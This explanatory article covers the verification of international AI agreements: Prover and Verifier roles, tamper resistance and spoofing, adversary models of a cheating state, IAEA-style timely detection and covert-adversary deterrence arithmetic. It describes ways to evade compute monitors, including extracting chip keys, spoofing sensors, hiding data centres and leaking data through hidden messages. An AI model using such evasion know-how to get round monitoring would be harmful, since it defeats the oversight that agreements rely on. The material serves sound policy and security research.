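# Adversary assumptions and tamper resistance in the verification of international AI agreements

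## The verification problem and its basic terms

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. For artificial intelligence, it is still mostly a plan. States might one day agree to train no model above a certain size, or to test whether each leading model would be useful to weapons makers before releasing it widely. A government that keeps such a promise while its rival breaks it loses ground in a technology both regard as strategic, so neither has much reason to sign unless it can check on the other.

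Most proposals put the checks on hardware. Training a leading model (the long computation that produces it) takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months, and so does inference, the running of the finished model, once enough people use it. Inspectors can count chips, which come through a narrow supply chain, whereas data and algorithms fit on a disk and can be copied by anyone who has them. But the state under inspection controls the chips. They are on its territory, in buildings that its own people guard, and it can spend a government's money on hiding what they do.

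### The research and the diplomacy

Three long studies describe the field. The earliest, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It explains how the United States and China could each check that the other was following a bilateral agreement. It covers three goals: locating the world's AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a safety test examines the model it is supposed to examine. Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely feasible even at short notice, given a great deal of political will. Most of the technical methods need years of development, and until they are ready, Scher and Thiergart would often use inspectors instead.

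A second group, of 27 authors led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assumed that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, they judged that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. They expected only limited success for AI-enabled weapons.

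The third, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is a working paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and had not yet gone through formal peer review when it was published. It draws on 18 expert interviews and focuses on combining methods so that one covers for another's failure. It describes six "layers" of checks. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use monitoring devices outside them, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services). Baker, Kulp and colleagues found a plausible defence on paper for every way around these layers that they could think of, but they still expect a cheating state to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

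These three sources are somewhat weaker evidence for feasibility than three independent ones would be, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports. The optimism in each is also conditional, and much of the equipment it depends on does not exist yet.

That equipment also needs funding. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the open challenges affecting all the technical layers, and suggest government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as possible sources.

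The newest overview is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November by authors from both countries. They sort the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take further research and testing.

Governments have gone less far. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving their content or a timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury secretary said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar reported in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans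 should always be involved ...*

### Prover, Verifier and declarations

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms *Prover* and *Verifier* from computer security. The Prover, here a state together with the firms under its control, tries to demonstrate its compliance, honestly or otherwise. The Verifier is the state or international body that checks this compliance. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states. In a two-sided agreement, each government is both Prover and Verifier.

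Verification starts from a *declaration*, a confidential report in which the Prover states which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. Ownership is the less sensitive part. The two Cold War superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and a list of data centres is hardly more sensitive than that. A full account of use includes the training data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies these has the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want this part of the declaration to pass through technology that lets a Verifier run agreed tests on the material without being able to copy it.

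The Verifier must find out whether the declaration is correct and complete. Punishing a violator is a separate job, which the IAEA leaves to states in the nuclear field, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. A Prover gains little by refusing to cooperate, because an agreement can define refusal as a violation and other states can presume that it conceals a worse one.

Suppose a state declares one cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and at that price the chips alone cost $3 billion. The agreement forbids any training run above a fixed amount of computation unless the other side has approved it. The state reports that over the past three months, 60,000 of the chips answered users' questions with an approved model, and the other 40,000 trained a series of small translation models, all far below the limit.

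### Four things the Verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues start from a framework that the IAEA uses and break verification into four subgoals, each corresponding to a different way of cheating with, or around, those 100,000 chips.

The Verifier needs to check that the Prover has reported its declared work accurately. The Prover might report the correct number of chips and hours but have used all 40,000 chips for the three months to train one large forbidden model instead of any translation models. To catch this, the Verifier needs evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared results. For instance, it could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on chips it trusts and check whether it gets roughly the same numbers.

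*The declared work obeys the rules.* A Prover can declare its work truthfully and still be in breach, hoping that nobody reads the declaration closely. For example, one of the translation models might exceed the limit. Under a different rule, the violation might be in the training data. Baker and colleagues give the example of an honest declaration that lists prohibited biological sequence data. The Verifier already knows what the Prover did and has to check whether the agreement allows it.

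The Verifier must check that known data centres do no undeclared work. The translation models may be real but have needed only 25,000 chips, which leaves 15,000 free for something else. In compute accounting, the Verifier estimates how much work the cluster did in total, perhaps from its power consumption, subtracts the work that the declaration explains, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the estimate is off by 5 per cent, the Verifier cannot account for 3.6 million of them, the output of 5,000 chips running continuously. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips over several months, so an error of this size could conceal the kind of project that worries the other side.

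*No hidden clusters exist.* Activity at the declared cluster can comply fully with the agreement while another cluster runs in an undeclared building or in an undisclosed hall of the same data centre. If training can be spread over many small sites, there may be no large secret building to find, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for data centres.

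If all four statements are true, it follows that the Prover cannot have made any large forbidden use of its chips. In practice, the Verifier will have only some degree of confidence in each statement, and a Prover that has decided to cheat will look for the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose the Verifier would catch 95 per cent of violations of three of the subgoals, but only 30 per cent of attempts to hide a cluster. Such a Prover would try to hide a cluster, so the Verifier would catch only about 30 per cent of violations overall, and better power meters in the declared data centre would not raise that figure.

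Baker and colleagues qualify this in two ways. The route least likely to be detected may also be the most expensive, since a hidden cluster costs a great deal to build, and this could push the Prover towards a riskier one. A Prover might also cheat a little in several places, using some spare chips in the declared cluster and some in a small secret one, so that no single check finds enough to raise an alarm. As a precaution, they suggest setting the alarm threshold for each subgoal below the agreement's limit, for example at half of it.

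### When the owner may be the attacker

Designers of ordinary computer security assume that a machine's owner wants to protect it. A bank that buys a server locks the room, vets the technicians, reads the logs and installs the updates. The server's designer can rely on these precautions and focus on outsiders.

This arrangement is reversed for the 100,000 chips, because the guards, the technicians who could open a server and the engineers who supply its electricity all work for the Prover. A burglar in a data centre has minutes before somebody comes, whereas the Prover can take as long as it likes. The Prover can also buy more chips of the same model to practise on.

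Milder cases of people tampering with devices in their possession are common. Some householders slow their electricity meters, and some iPhone owners "jailbreak" their phones to remove Apple's restrictions. Apple has made jailbreaking much harder over the years, so defending a device against its owner is not hopeless. The comparison understates the difficulty, though, because Scher and Thiergart ask for safeguards that hold against well-resourced states, whose intelligence services give them capabilities that very few jailbreakers have.

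The Prover also has reason to be suspicious, because a monitoring device that the Verifier attaches to the chips might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and it would sit beside some of the most valuable files in the country. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Baker and colleagues propose devices that are as simple as possible, identical for all parties and open to examination by both sides. Even so, the two sides' concerns conflict, because an enclosure that keeps the Prover from altering a device also makes it harder for the Prover to see what the device contains.

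### Tampering and spoofing

*Tamper resistance* describes how well a device withstands interference. It covers three properties that are easy to confuse.

A *tamper-evident* device retains signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A jam jar lid works this way, with a button in the middle that pops up when someone breaks the vacuum. The button doesn't prevent anyone from opening the jar, and it is useful only if someone checks it. Baker and colleagues use the term for features that an attacker cannot practically disable in secret, so they call for inspections of randomly chosen devices. They also count it as tampering when a Prover switches off a security feature that the manufacturer made optional.

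A *tamper-responsive* device senses interference and reacts at once. For example, some boxes that security firms use to carry cash spray the banknotes with dye when forced open. Computer hardware usually reacts by erasing its secret keys, the numbers it uses to prove its identity or unlock its data. Scher and Thiergart mention a more drastic design, an enclosure that destroys the chip inside it.

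A *tamper-proof* device is one that cannot be successfully interfered with. No real device fully meets this ideal, though some come closer than others. Even good safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes they can withstand attack with tools.

How much protection against tampering a verification scheme needs depends on what the device is for. If the device only collects evidence, a seal that shows tampering may be enough, provided that inspectors find the break early enough for other states to respond. Baker and colleagues require only this for the chip features that would record a cluster's work. A chip meant to refuse forbidden training needs more, because once the Prover has broken the lock, it can use the chip even if a seal reveals the break. For such chips they specify tamper-proofing, which they say faces major technical challenges.

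*Spoofing* means feeding the Verifier false evidence that looks authentic. For example, a child who wants a day off school might hold a thermometer against a lamp. The thermometer is undamaged and accurate, so a seal on it would not help. A Prover could do something similar to a sensor in a data centre, or could hand over plausible records of a training run that never took place.

A Prover can also combine spoofing and tampering. In one proposal for locating AI chips, each chip replies to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. The chip uses a secret key to prove that the replies are its own. A Prover that extracts the key can move the chip elsewhere and leave another machine in the declared building to reply in its place.

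## What a cheating state is assumed to be able to do

Whether a Prover could extract a chip's key and run the chip somewhere else depends on the Prover's money, engineers and fear of discovery. Security engineers use an *adversary model* to describe what an attacker can do, what it wants and what it will avoid. A safeguard that defeats a smuggler may fail against an intelligence service, so a claim that a device is secure means little unless the designer specifies the attacker.

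### What the state can command

The Prover has the machines, so it can try to tamper with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how an owner might cheat a built-in meter that counts a chip's computations. The owner could open the chip and alter the meter so that it undercounts, or cut the power at a moment that helps with other tampering.

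Scher and Thiergart also allow for a Prover that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading verification. They warn against assuming that a state could not do something merely because AI companies do not do it today. A company may choose a method because it saves some money, but a government that has to hide its work can ignore the saving. It could, for instance, spread a training run over many sites of about 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart want safeguards to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years. They would still accept weaker measures, especially in combination.

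A state also controls many of the places where evidence would turn up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting violations and suggests how a state might evade each. The state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. It could build the data centre inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, pay for it through shell companies, and stay out of customs records by making chips domestically. Witnesses also live under the state's laws, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the Verifier. The state can also choose its accomplices carefully, and Baker and colleagues consider a violator that involves only a small group of people whom it has vetted and keeps under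 surveillance.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a state can build a copy of the monitoring equipment and test attacks on it in secret. The state would then use only the attacks that had proved reliable, and the Verifier would never see the failures. Cankaya also assumes that both governments have the world's most advanced offensive cyber capabilities, with AI to assist them.

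In the system that Cankaya proposes, monitors inside the data centre regularly send the Verifier hash commitments, short fingerprints that bind the Prover to its records. If the Prover disabled a monitor, the fingerprints would stop arriving. To cheat undetected, the Prover would have to take over the monitor, make it send false fingerprints, and then pass a later test in which the Verifier asks for the data behind them.

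### RAND's scale of attackers

Scher and Thiergart tell readers to imagine an attacker at OC5, the highest of five levels of operational capacity (OC) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 covers professionals looking for an easy target, and OC3 covers criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. OC4 covers standard operations by the institutions with the greatest cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers those institutions' top-priority operations.

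The RAND report is about preventing the theft of AI models. Its OC5 category describes the Prover's skill reasonably well, but it understates the Prover's access and leaves out its need to stay hidden. A thief has to reach the machines first, but the Prover owns them, which is why Scher and Thiergart specify OC5 "with physical access to the AI chips". A thief can also disappear once it has copied the files, whereas a Prover that cheats has to avoid detection for as long as the agreement lasts.

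### When every company works for the state

Baker and colleagues assume that the Verifier cannot rely on a computer chip's designer, the factory that made it or the cloud company that runs it, because a government may have coordinated them all against the Verifier. An ordinary customer who doubts a chip can usually ask one of these parties and trust the answer.

Assuming that a state might tamper with its hardware and code adds a lot of work to verification. Someone has to check that a chip's physical layout matches the design its maker disclosed. AI chips contain counters that record how much work they do, but a Verifier that cannot trust the counters needs separate sensors. The training code is also suspect, because its author may have written it to fool the test.

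Security researchers do not normally work on this problem. Baker and colleagues report that a large fraction of the computer security experts they interviewed, from universities and industry, pointed out ways these scenarios differ from their usual threat models. This report rests on three interviews, so it is thin evidence about the profession as a whole, but it fits their finding that most of the specific problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The partial exceptions they mention are small next to the billions of dollars an attacker in these papers may have: $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

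A treaty can also give the defender options that a software company lacks, such as stationing inspectors in the other party's buildings.

The assumption that everyone colludes is more realistic for some Provers than for others, because a government can give orders only to companies within its reach. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip supply chain dominated by a few companies, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing, mostly in countries allied with the United States. If a Chinese Verifier is inspecting an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, it is sensible to assume that the designer is on the Prover's side. If the same chips were in China and the Verifier were American, the designer would be more likely to side with the Verifier, and the Prover would have to worry about what was inside them. If a Chinese company had designed and made the chips at home, the designer would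 again be likely to side with the Prover. An agreement that has to work in both directions needs to cover all these cases, so the worst case is a fair starting point for a general design, though it exaggerates the difficulty of some inspections.

Collusion also makes it harder to assign blame, because a company may break the rules without its government's knowledge, or the government may later claim that it did. Baker and colleagues suggest that requiring governments to report violations could help. One could reasonably expect a government to notice violations on its own territory sooner than a foreign Verifier would, so its failure to report one could count as a sign of complicity.

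### What the state wants

O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification of attackers from Onni Aarne and colleagues' 2024 work on governable chips. In *minimally adversarial* settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In *covertly adversarial* settings, they will spend substantial sums but want to avoid being caught. In *openly adversarial* settings, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

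Most of the work on verification concerns covert cheating. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on secret violations and leave enforcement aside. Harack and colleagues describe states that try to demonstrate their compliance while also looking for ways around the checks, which they admit is paradoxical. This behavior makes sense if the state wants the agreement to survive, so that the other side keeps its promise, but also wants the advantage of breaking its own.

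That advantage could be large. Scher and Thiergart explain that the country that develops a more capable model may keep most of the benefits, while the whole world shares the risk of catastrophe. If its government also thinks the risk is fairly low, cheating can seem worthwhile.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The chips are where they should be and the model is the one the Prover declared, so only the inputs and outputs would reveal the violation. Cankaya argues that a system that could catch this by re-running recorded work and checking the result against the network traffic could also catch an unapproved model or a secret training run.

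This choice of attacker makes the system's requirements much stricter. To detect misuse of an approved model, Cankaya wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input). A treaty that only limited the size of training runs could be verified with less evidence. Cankaya asks readers whether the requirement is too ambitious, which depends on what the states have agreed to forbid.

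### The Verifier as a second attacker

The Prover also needs an adversary model, in which the Verifier is the attacker. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting government may work with its domestic companies to steal the Prover's model weights, code and training data. This attacker is much closer to the thief that RAND's scale describes.

Cankaya identifies three ways a malicious Verifier could leak information. It could hide it in the messages its device is supposed to send, use a side channel such as radio emissions, or compromise the guards and inspectors. To guard against hidden messages, the Prover receives a copy of everything the device sends and recomputes the fingerprints, so an extra message would stand out. Sensors monitor for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors work in teams with mixed backgrounds and watch each other.

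Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such devices off the internet in many cases to guard against sabotage, the Prover's other worry about them. The Verifier then could not easily send a command to many devices at once, and the devices could not easily send data back to it.

The Prover needs to know that nothing except the agreed results gets out, which is easier to ensure if the results are very short. A daily answer of "pass" or "fail" is 3,650 bits over ten years, less than half a kilobyte, which is far too little to smuggle out a large model. But the limit protects the Prover only if the Prover also controls every other way information could leave the room.

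Researchers disagree about who should make the device. Baker and colleagues hope both sides could come to trust a shared design by overseeing its manufacture, scanning the finished devices and taking some apart. They expect this to be harder for the chips that analyse the data than for simple sensors. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a cutting-edge chip after manufacture without destroying it, so they see more promise in narrow-purpose devices that the parties could make together in less advanced factories. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors it has made and assembled at home, and does not trust others even after an inspection. The only parts both sides have to trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect.

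Cankaya assumes that inspection can achieve less, so the system should survive more kinds of attack, but it has to duplicate computations on separate devices and compare the results. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and says its threat model is underdeveloped and needs criticism from security experts.

A Verifier can abuse its position without stealing anything. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators who know too much about how people use chips and have too much power to restrict that use could suppress legitimate work.

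### How the research agendas compare

Earlier proposals already assumed a hostile attacker. According to Wasil and colleagues, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work included activity logs on chips, which inspectors could use to check what the chips had done. It covered only large-scale computation, as does the work of Baker and colleagues. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues assumed a party that was actively hiding data centres or training, but they left it to others to carry out a full exercise in attacking and defending a verification system. Later work describes the attacker's resources and allies in more detail.

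| Source | The attacker, in its words | Who or what is trusted | Who may collude | What size of violation matters | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | "explicitly attempting to 'hide' unauthorized data centers" | Inspectors; chip makers that accept hardware rules | A state and its AI developers, sometimes through shell companies | Training or data centres above an agreed limit | Enforcement, use of finished models, full attack exercises |
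| Scher and Thiergart | "potentially billions of dollars to subvert verification mechanisms" | Inspectors; facilities and processors that both sides accept | A state and its AI projects, possibly with chip producers | Training above a limit; sites of about 5,000 chips may count | Enforcement; mostly also open violations |
| Harack and colleagues | "simultaneously seeking ways to circumvent verification" | Hardware that both sides inspect and monitor; a neutral data centre | A state, including its army and intelligence services | Potentially small models and small data centres | Promises about intentions; the detailed content of rules |
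| Baker and colleagues | "may all collude against a separate Verifier" | Devices that both sides have vetted; the Verifier's own suppliers | Chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users | Thousands of high-end chips over several months | Small-scale use, enforcement, the choice of rules and Verifier |
| O'Gara and colleagues | "potentially up to and including state-level actors" | Implicitly, the chip's maker and the issuer of its licence | Chip owners, perhaps with internet providers | The most advanced AI development | The policy question of how to issue licences |
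| Cankaya | "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies" | Each side's own processors; simple parts open to inspection | A government and all its companies, on both sides | An open question | Details of securing construction and supply |

The overlap in authorship among the three long studies extends to the other papers. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote the papers by O'Gara and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, and Aarne also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues. Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for comments.

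The sources disagree about how large a violation must be to matter. Baker and colleagues treat a few hundred chips in a university basement as out of scope, while Harack and colleagues want methods that could eventually extend to relatively small models. A safeguard that works well if only large violations matter can be useless if small ones matter too.

### An attacker without limits

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor". By this definition, no measure would be tamper-proof against an attacker with unlimited capabilities and an unlimited budget.

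There are still reasons to assume a very strong attacker. Nobody outside an intelligence service knows exactly what it can do, and equipment that inspectors install today may have to last for years. Harack and colleagues defend their pessimistic assumptions by arguing that proposals that work under them will probably also work under easier conditions. Underestimating the attacker would be worse than overestimating it, because states might give up a military advantage in return for checks that their rival could evade.

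But pessimistic assumptions could also lead governments to reject a workable agreement because its equipment is imperfect, or to wait years for better chips while the number of unmonitored ones grows. Cankaya rejects the goal of making secret computation physically impossible everywhere, and wants monitoring equipment that states could install within weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. For the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, worth $3 billion, this means less than $300 million and ideally less than $30 million. A defender with that budget cannot outspend a state at every point the state might attack.

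Assuming a near-unlimited attacker is most useful for testing a single component. The designer of a seal or a secure chip should assume that the Prover has a laboratory, plenty of spare copies and years to practise, and then ask what would reveal the cheating after the component failed. If the designer of the whole system assumes the same about every component at once, nothing is left that could reveal the cheating.

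Researchers often take a capability away from the attacker when they cannot build a device that withstands it. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that tampering by a highly capable state leaves a trace, so Cankaya proposes using cameras, sensors or guards to watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Harack and colleagues likewise assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Under these schemes the Prover still owns the chips but no longer has unlimited private access to them, and security relies less on the hardware and more on the people and cameras around it.

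Combining several safeguards also helps, though possibly less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If three checks each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it in less than 3 per cent of cases. But one government may be able to attack all three together, and if it has practised on a replica, it can wait until it has a method that defeats them all. Cankaya replies that this is still difficult, because the attack has to get through every layer at the same time, on every attempt.

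### The limits that remain

All these schemes assume some limit on the attacker, most often that it needs to stay hidden. A state that does not mind being caught can expel the inspectors and use its chips as it likes, and no sensor will prevent that. If it does mind, the risk of a single detected failure may be enough to deter it, but only if other governments would believe what the sensor shows. A failed check might come from a software error or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, and a Prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that can distinguish cheating from error.

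Thousands of chips are harder to hide than a dozen, and Baker and colleagues rely on this when they define large-scale use. But they concede that running an advanced model may be dangerous even on a small scale, and that such use would need few people and could draw too little power to distinguish from sensor error. Cankaya leaves open how much secret computing would matter and how many hidden training runs would defeat an agreement to slow down. Engineers need such figures to determine how accurate a sensor must be.

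The figure will also change. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a dangerous model, a project that would have used 10,000 chips for six months would need only 5,000 for the same six months. Baker and colleagues think that verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent any particular capability from spreading. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become widely available.

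Time also limits the violator. A large training run lasts months, so the Verifier has many chances to notice it. Wasil and colleagues want a warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Safeguards can help by slowing the violator, as Scher and Thiergart propose, but faster chips and algorithms shorten the period in which a warning would be useful.

The Prover is also limited by the number of people it must trust, despite the assumption that everyone colludes, and that number may grow as it uses more of its powers. A government can order a company to cooperate, but it cannot be sure that every employee will keep the secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for its first Gemini models. A secret project might need far fewer, though it would also need people to run the data centre. Tampering with the equipment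 takes still more people. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

AI could weaken this limit by doing work that now requires engineers. Baker and colleagues expect that the state would still need some people to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. A state that could cheat with only those people would have far fewer possible informants.

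## Detecting cheating in time instead of making it impossible

IAEA nuclear inspectors also work in buildings that belong to the state they are checking, and they try to notice a diversion (the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use) early enough for other governments to respond. Nobody expects them to make cheating impossible, and the IAEA admits in its *Safeguards Glossary* that it cannot give absolute assurance that a state is keeping its promises. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the IAEA document behind this approach, which pairs timely detection with "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

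If the same approach worked for AI, the equipment in a data centre would only have to reveal cheating soon enough, and often enough, to deter a government from trying it, even if the Prover could eventually defeat the equipment.

### What counts as timely

Timely detection requires deciding how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss. According to Cochran, a group of technical advisers gave the IAEA numerical goals in 1977 for the amount of material, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The IAEA accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

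A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates it for the worst case, in which the state already has every facility it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts.

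The IAEA's estimates of conversion time appear below, next to the inspection goals that Cochran quotes from an older edition of the glossary.

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Compounds and mixtures of these, not yet used in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
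| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors must look for an *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. A state may prefer a *protracted diversion*, taking a little at a time and relying on measurement error to hide the loss. Cochran describes a plant that extracts about 800 kilograms of plutonium a year from 80 tonnes of used fuel. The plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, or 4 to 8 kilograms a year, and 8 kilograms is one significant quantity. A Verifier that estimates a data centre's computation to within 5 per cent has the same problem.

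Cochran thinks the detection goals are too slow. In 1945, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so an estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days is reasonable, and under a one-month goal a state could finish before anyone notices. Cochran also argues that even a month is far too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff could not report to their board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the bomb parts were ready. Detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond, so inspectors have the conversion time minus the time governments take to act.

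### A conversion time for AI

For AI, the corresponding interval begins when the Prover diverts chips to forbidden work and ends when it has a usable advantage. A Verifier as pessimistic as the IAEA would assume the Prover has already collected the data, written the code and tested both on a small scale, so only the computation remains.

The threshold that Baker and colleagues use for large-scale work, thousands of chips running for several months, is a rough counterpart to the significant quantity. The forbidden model in the earlier example needed 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. If the Prover diverted all 100,000 of its declared chips, and the work spread across them without loss, it would finish in 36 days. If it used only the 5,000 chips that a 5 per cent accounting error could hide, it would need 720 days. The Verifier therefore needs a quick check for abrupt diversion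 but can use a slower, more precise one for protracted diversion.

The conversion times Cochran discussed in 2005 also appear in the later edition of the IAEA's glossary, but the figures for AI would keep shrinking as algorithms improved.

It is also harder to say when the interval ends. A half-trained model may already be useful, or a finished one may be of little use until the Prover can run it on thousands of chips. A state that already has a forbidden model doesn't need to train anything and might get what it wants from the model within days, so the conversion time for that kind of violation is close to zero. Inspectors who find missing plutonium can in principle take it back, but they can never be sure they have found every copy of a model file.

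### An attacker that weighs the risk

Early detection helps stop a violation that has begun, and the risk of being caught may also deter the Prover from starting one. Cryptographers have a precise way to describe an attacker who can be deterred like this.

Cryptographers study how people who distrust each other can compute something together, such as the result of an election, without revealing their private inputs. Researchers traditionally assumed either that participants would follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, or that they would do anything to cheat. The first assumption is often too trusting, and protocols that are safe under the second were mostly too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a middle case, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this assumption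 fit many commercial, political and diplomatic settings.

Aumann and Lindell's protocols have a *deterrence factor*, ε, between 0 and 1. If a participant's strategy would succeed in cheating with some probability, the others must catch it with at least ε times that probability. The conference version of the paper explains why the chance of detection is tied to the chance of cheating. A participant that cheats only once in a hundred runs can be caught in at most one run in a hundred, so no protocol could guarantee catching it half the time.

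One of their protocols shows how random checks produce a deterrence factor. One participant prepares ten scrambled copies of a program and sends them to the other, who picks nine at random, has them opened and checks them. The two then use the tenth for the real computation. If the sender has corrupted one copy, the corruption goes unnoticed only if that copy is the tenth, so the deterrence factor ε is 9/10. The sender may still succeed, because covert security guarantees only a good chance of catching it.

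Cankaya applies the idea to the AI data centre. An openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure, whereas a covert one has to stay hidden every time. Suppose that a Prover can fool the monitoring equipment with 99 per cent reliability and has to do so once a day during a three-month training run. Its chance of getting through all 90 days is 0.99^90, or about 40 per cent. (This assumes that one day's luck has no bearing on the next. A Prover that has practised on a replica may have a method that works every day.)

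In Cankaya's version of the rule, cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Whether this rule is right depends on what happens to the gain after detection.

### Whether the cheater keeps the gain

Let G be the value to the Prover of cheating successfully, L the penalty if the Verifier catches the cheating, and p the probability of detection.

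Suppose that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. The Prover then receives G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so its expected return is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative, and cheating is a bad bet, when

p > G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 4, the Verifier needs to catch more than 10/14 of violations, or about 71 per cent. A larger gain raises this threshold, but any penalty keeps it below 100 per cent.

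Now suppose that detection comes too late and the Prover keeps the gain. It receives G in every case and loses L with probability p, for an expected return of G − pL. Cheating is a bad bet only when

pL > G,

which is Cankaya's rule. With the same numbers, a Prover that is certain to be caught gains 10, pays 4 and is still 6 ahead. Whenever G is larger than L, no probability of detection is high enough.

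Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction. In one version of their definition, a cheater learns the other participants' secrets even if they catch it. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. In a stronger version, the cheater learns nothing if the others catch it.

A training run that the Verifier interrupts halfway falls between the two cases. If the Prover keeps a fraction s of the gain after detection, the condition becomes

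p > G/((1 − s)G + L).

With G at 10 and L at 4, the required probability of detection rises from 71 to 83 per cent if the Prover keeps a fifth of the gain after being caught. If it keeps two-fifths, the requirement reaches 100 per cent and deterrence fails. A Verifier with excellent sensors but slow procedures could therefore deter less than one that has mediocre sensors but acts within a week.

Nobody can put reliable numbers into these conditions. Governments disagree about what an AI model is worth, and a leader may underestimate the chance of getting caught. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and claims only that it should rise as detection improves. The algebra is still useful for comparing designs because it separates the chance of detection, the speed of detection and the penalty.

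### How many records to check

A Verifier cannot examine everything a large data centre does, so most proposals rely on random samples. In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the Verifier holds fingerprints of the data centre's traffic and later chooses which underlying records to test.

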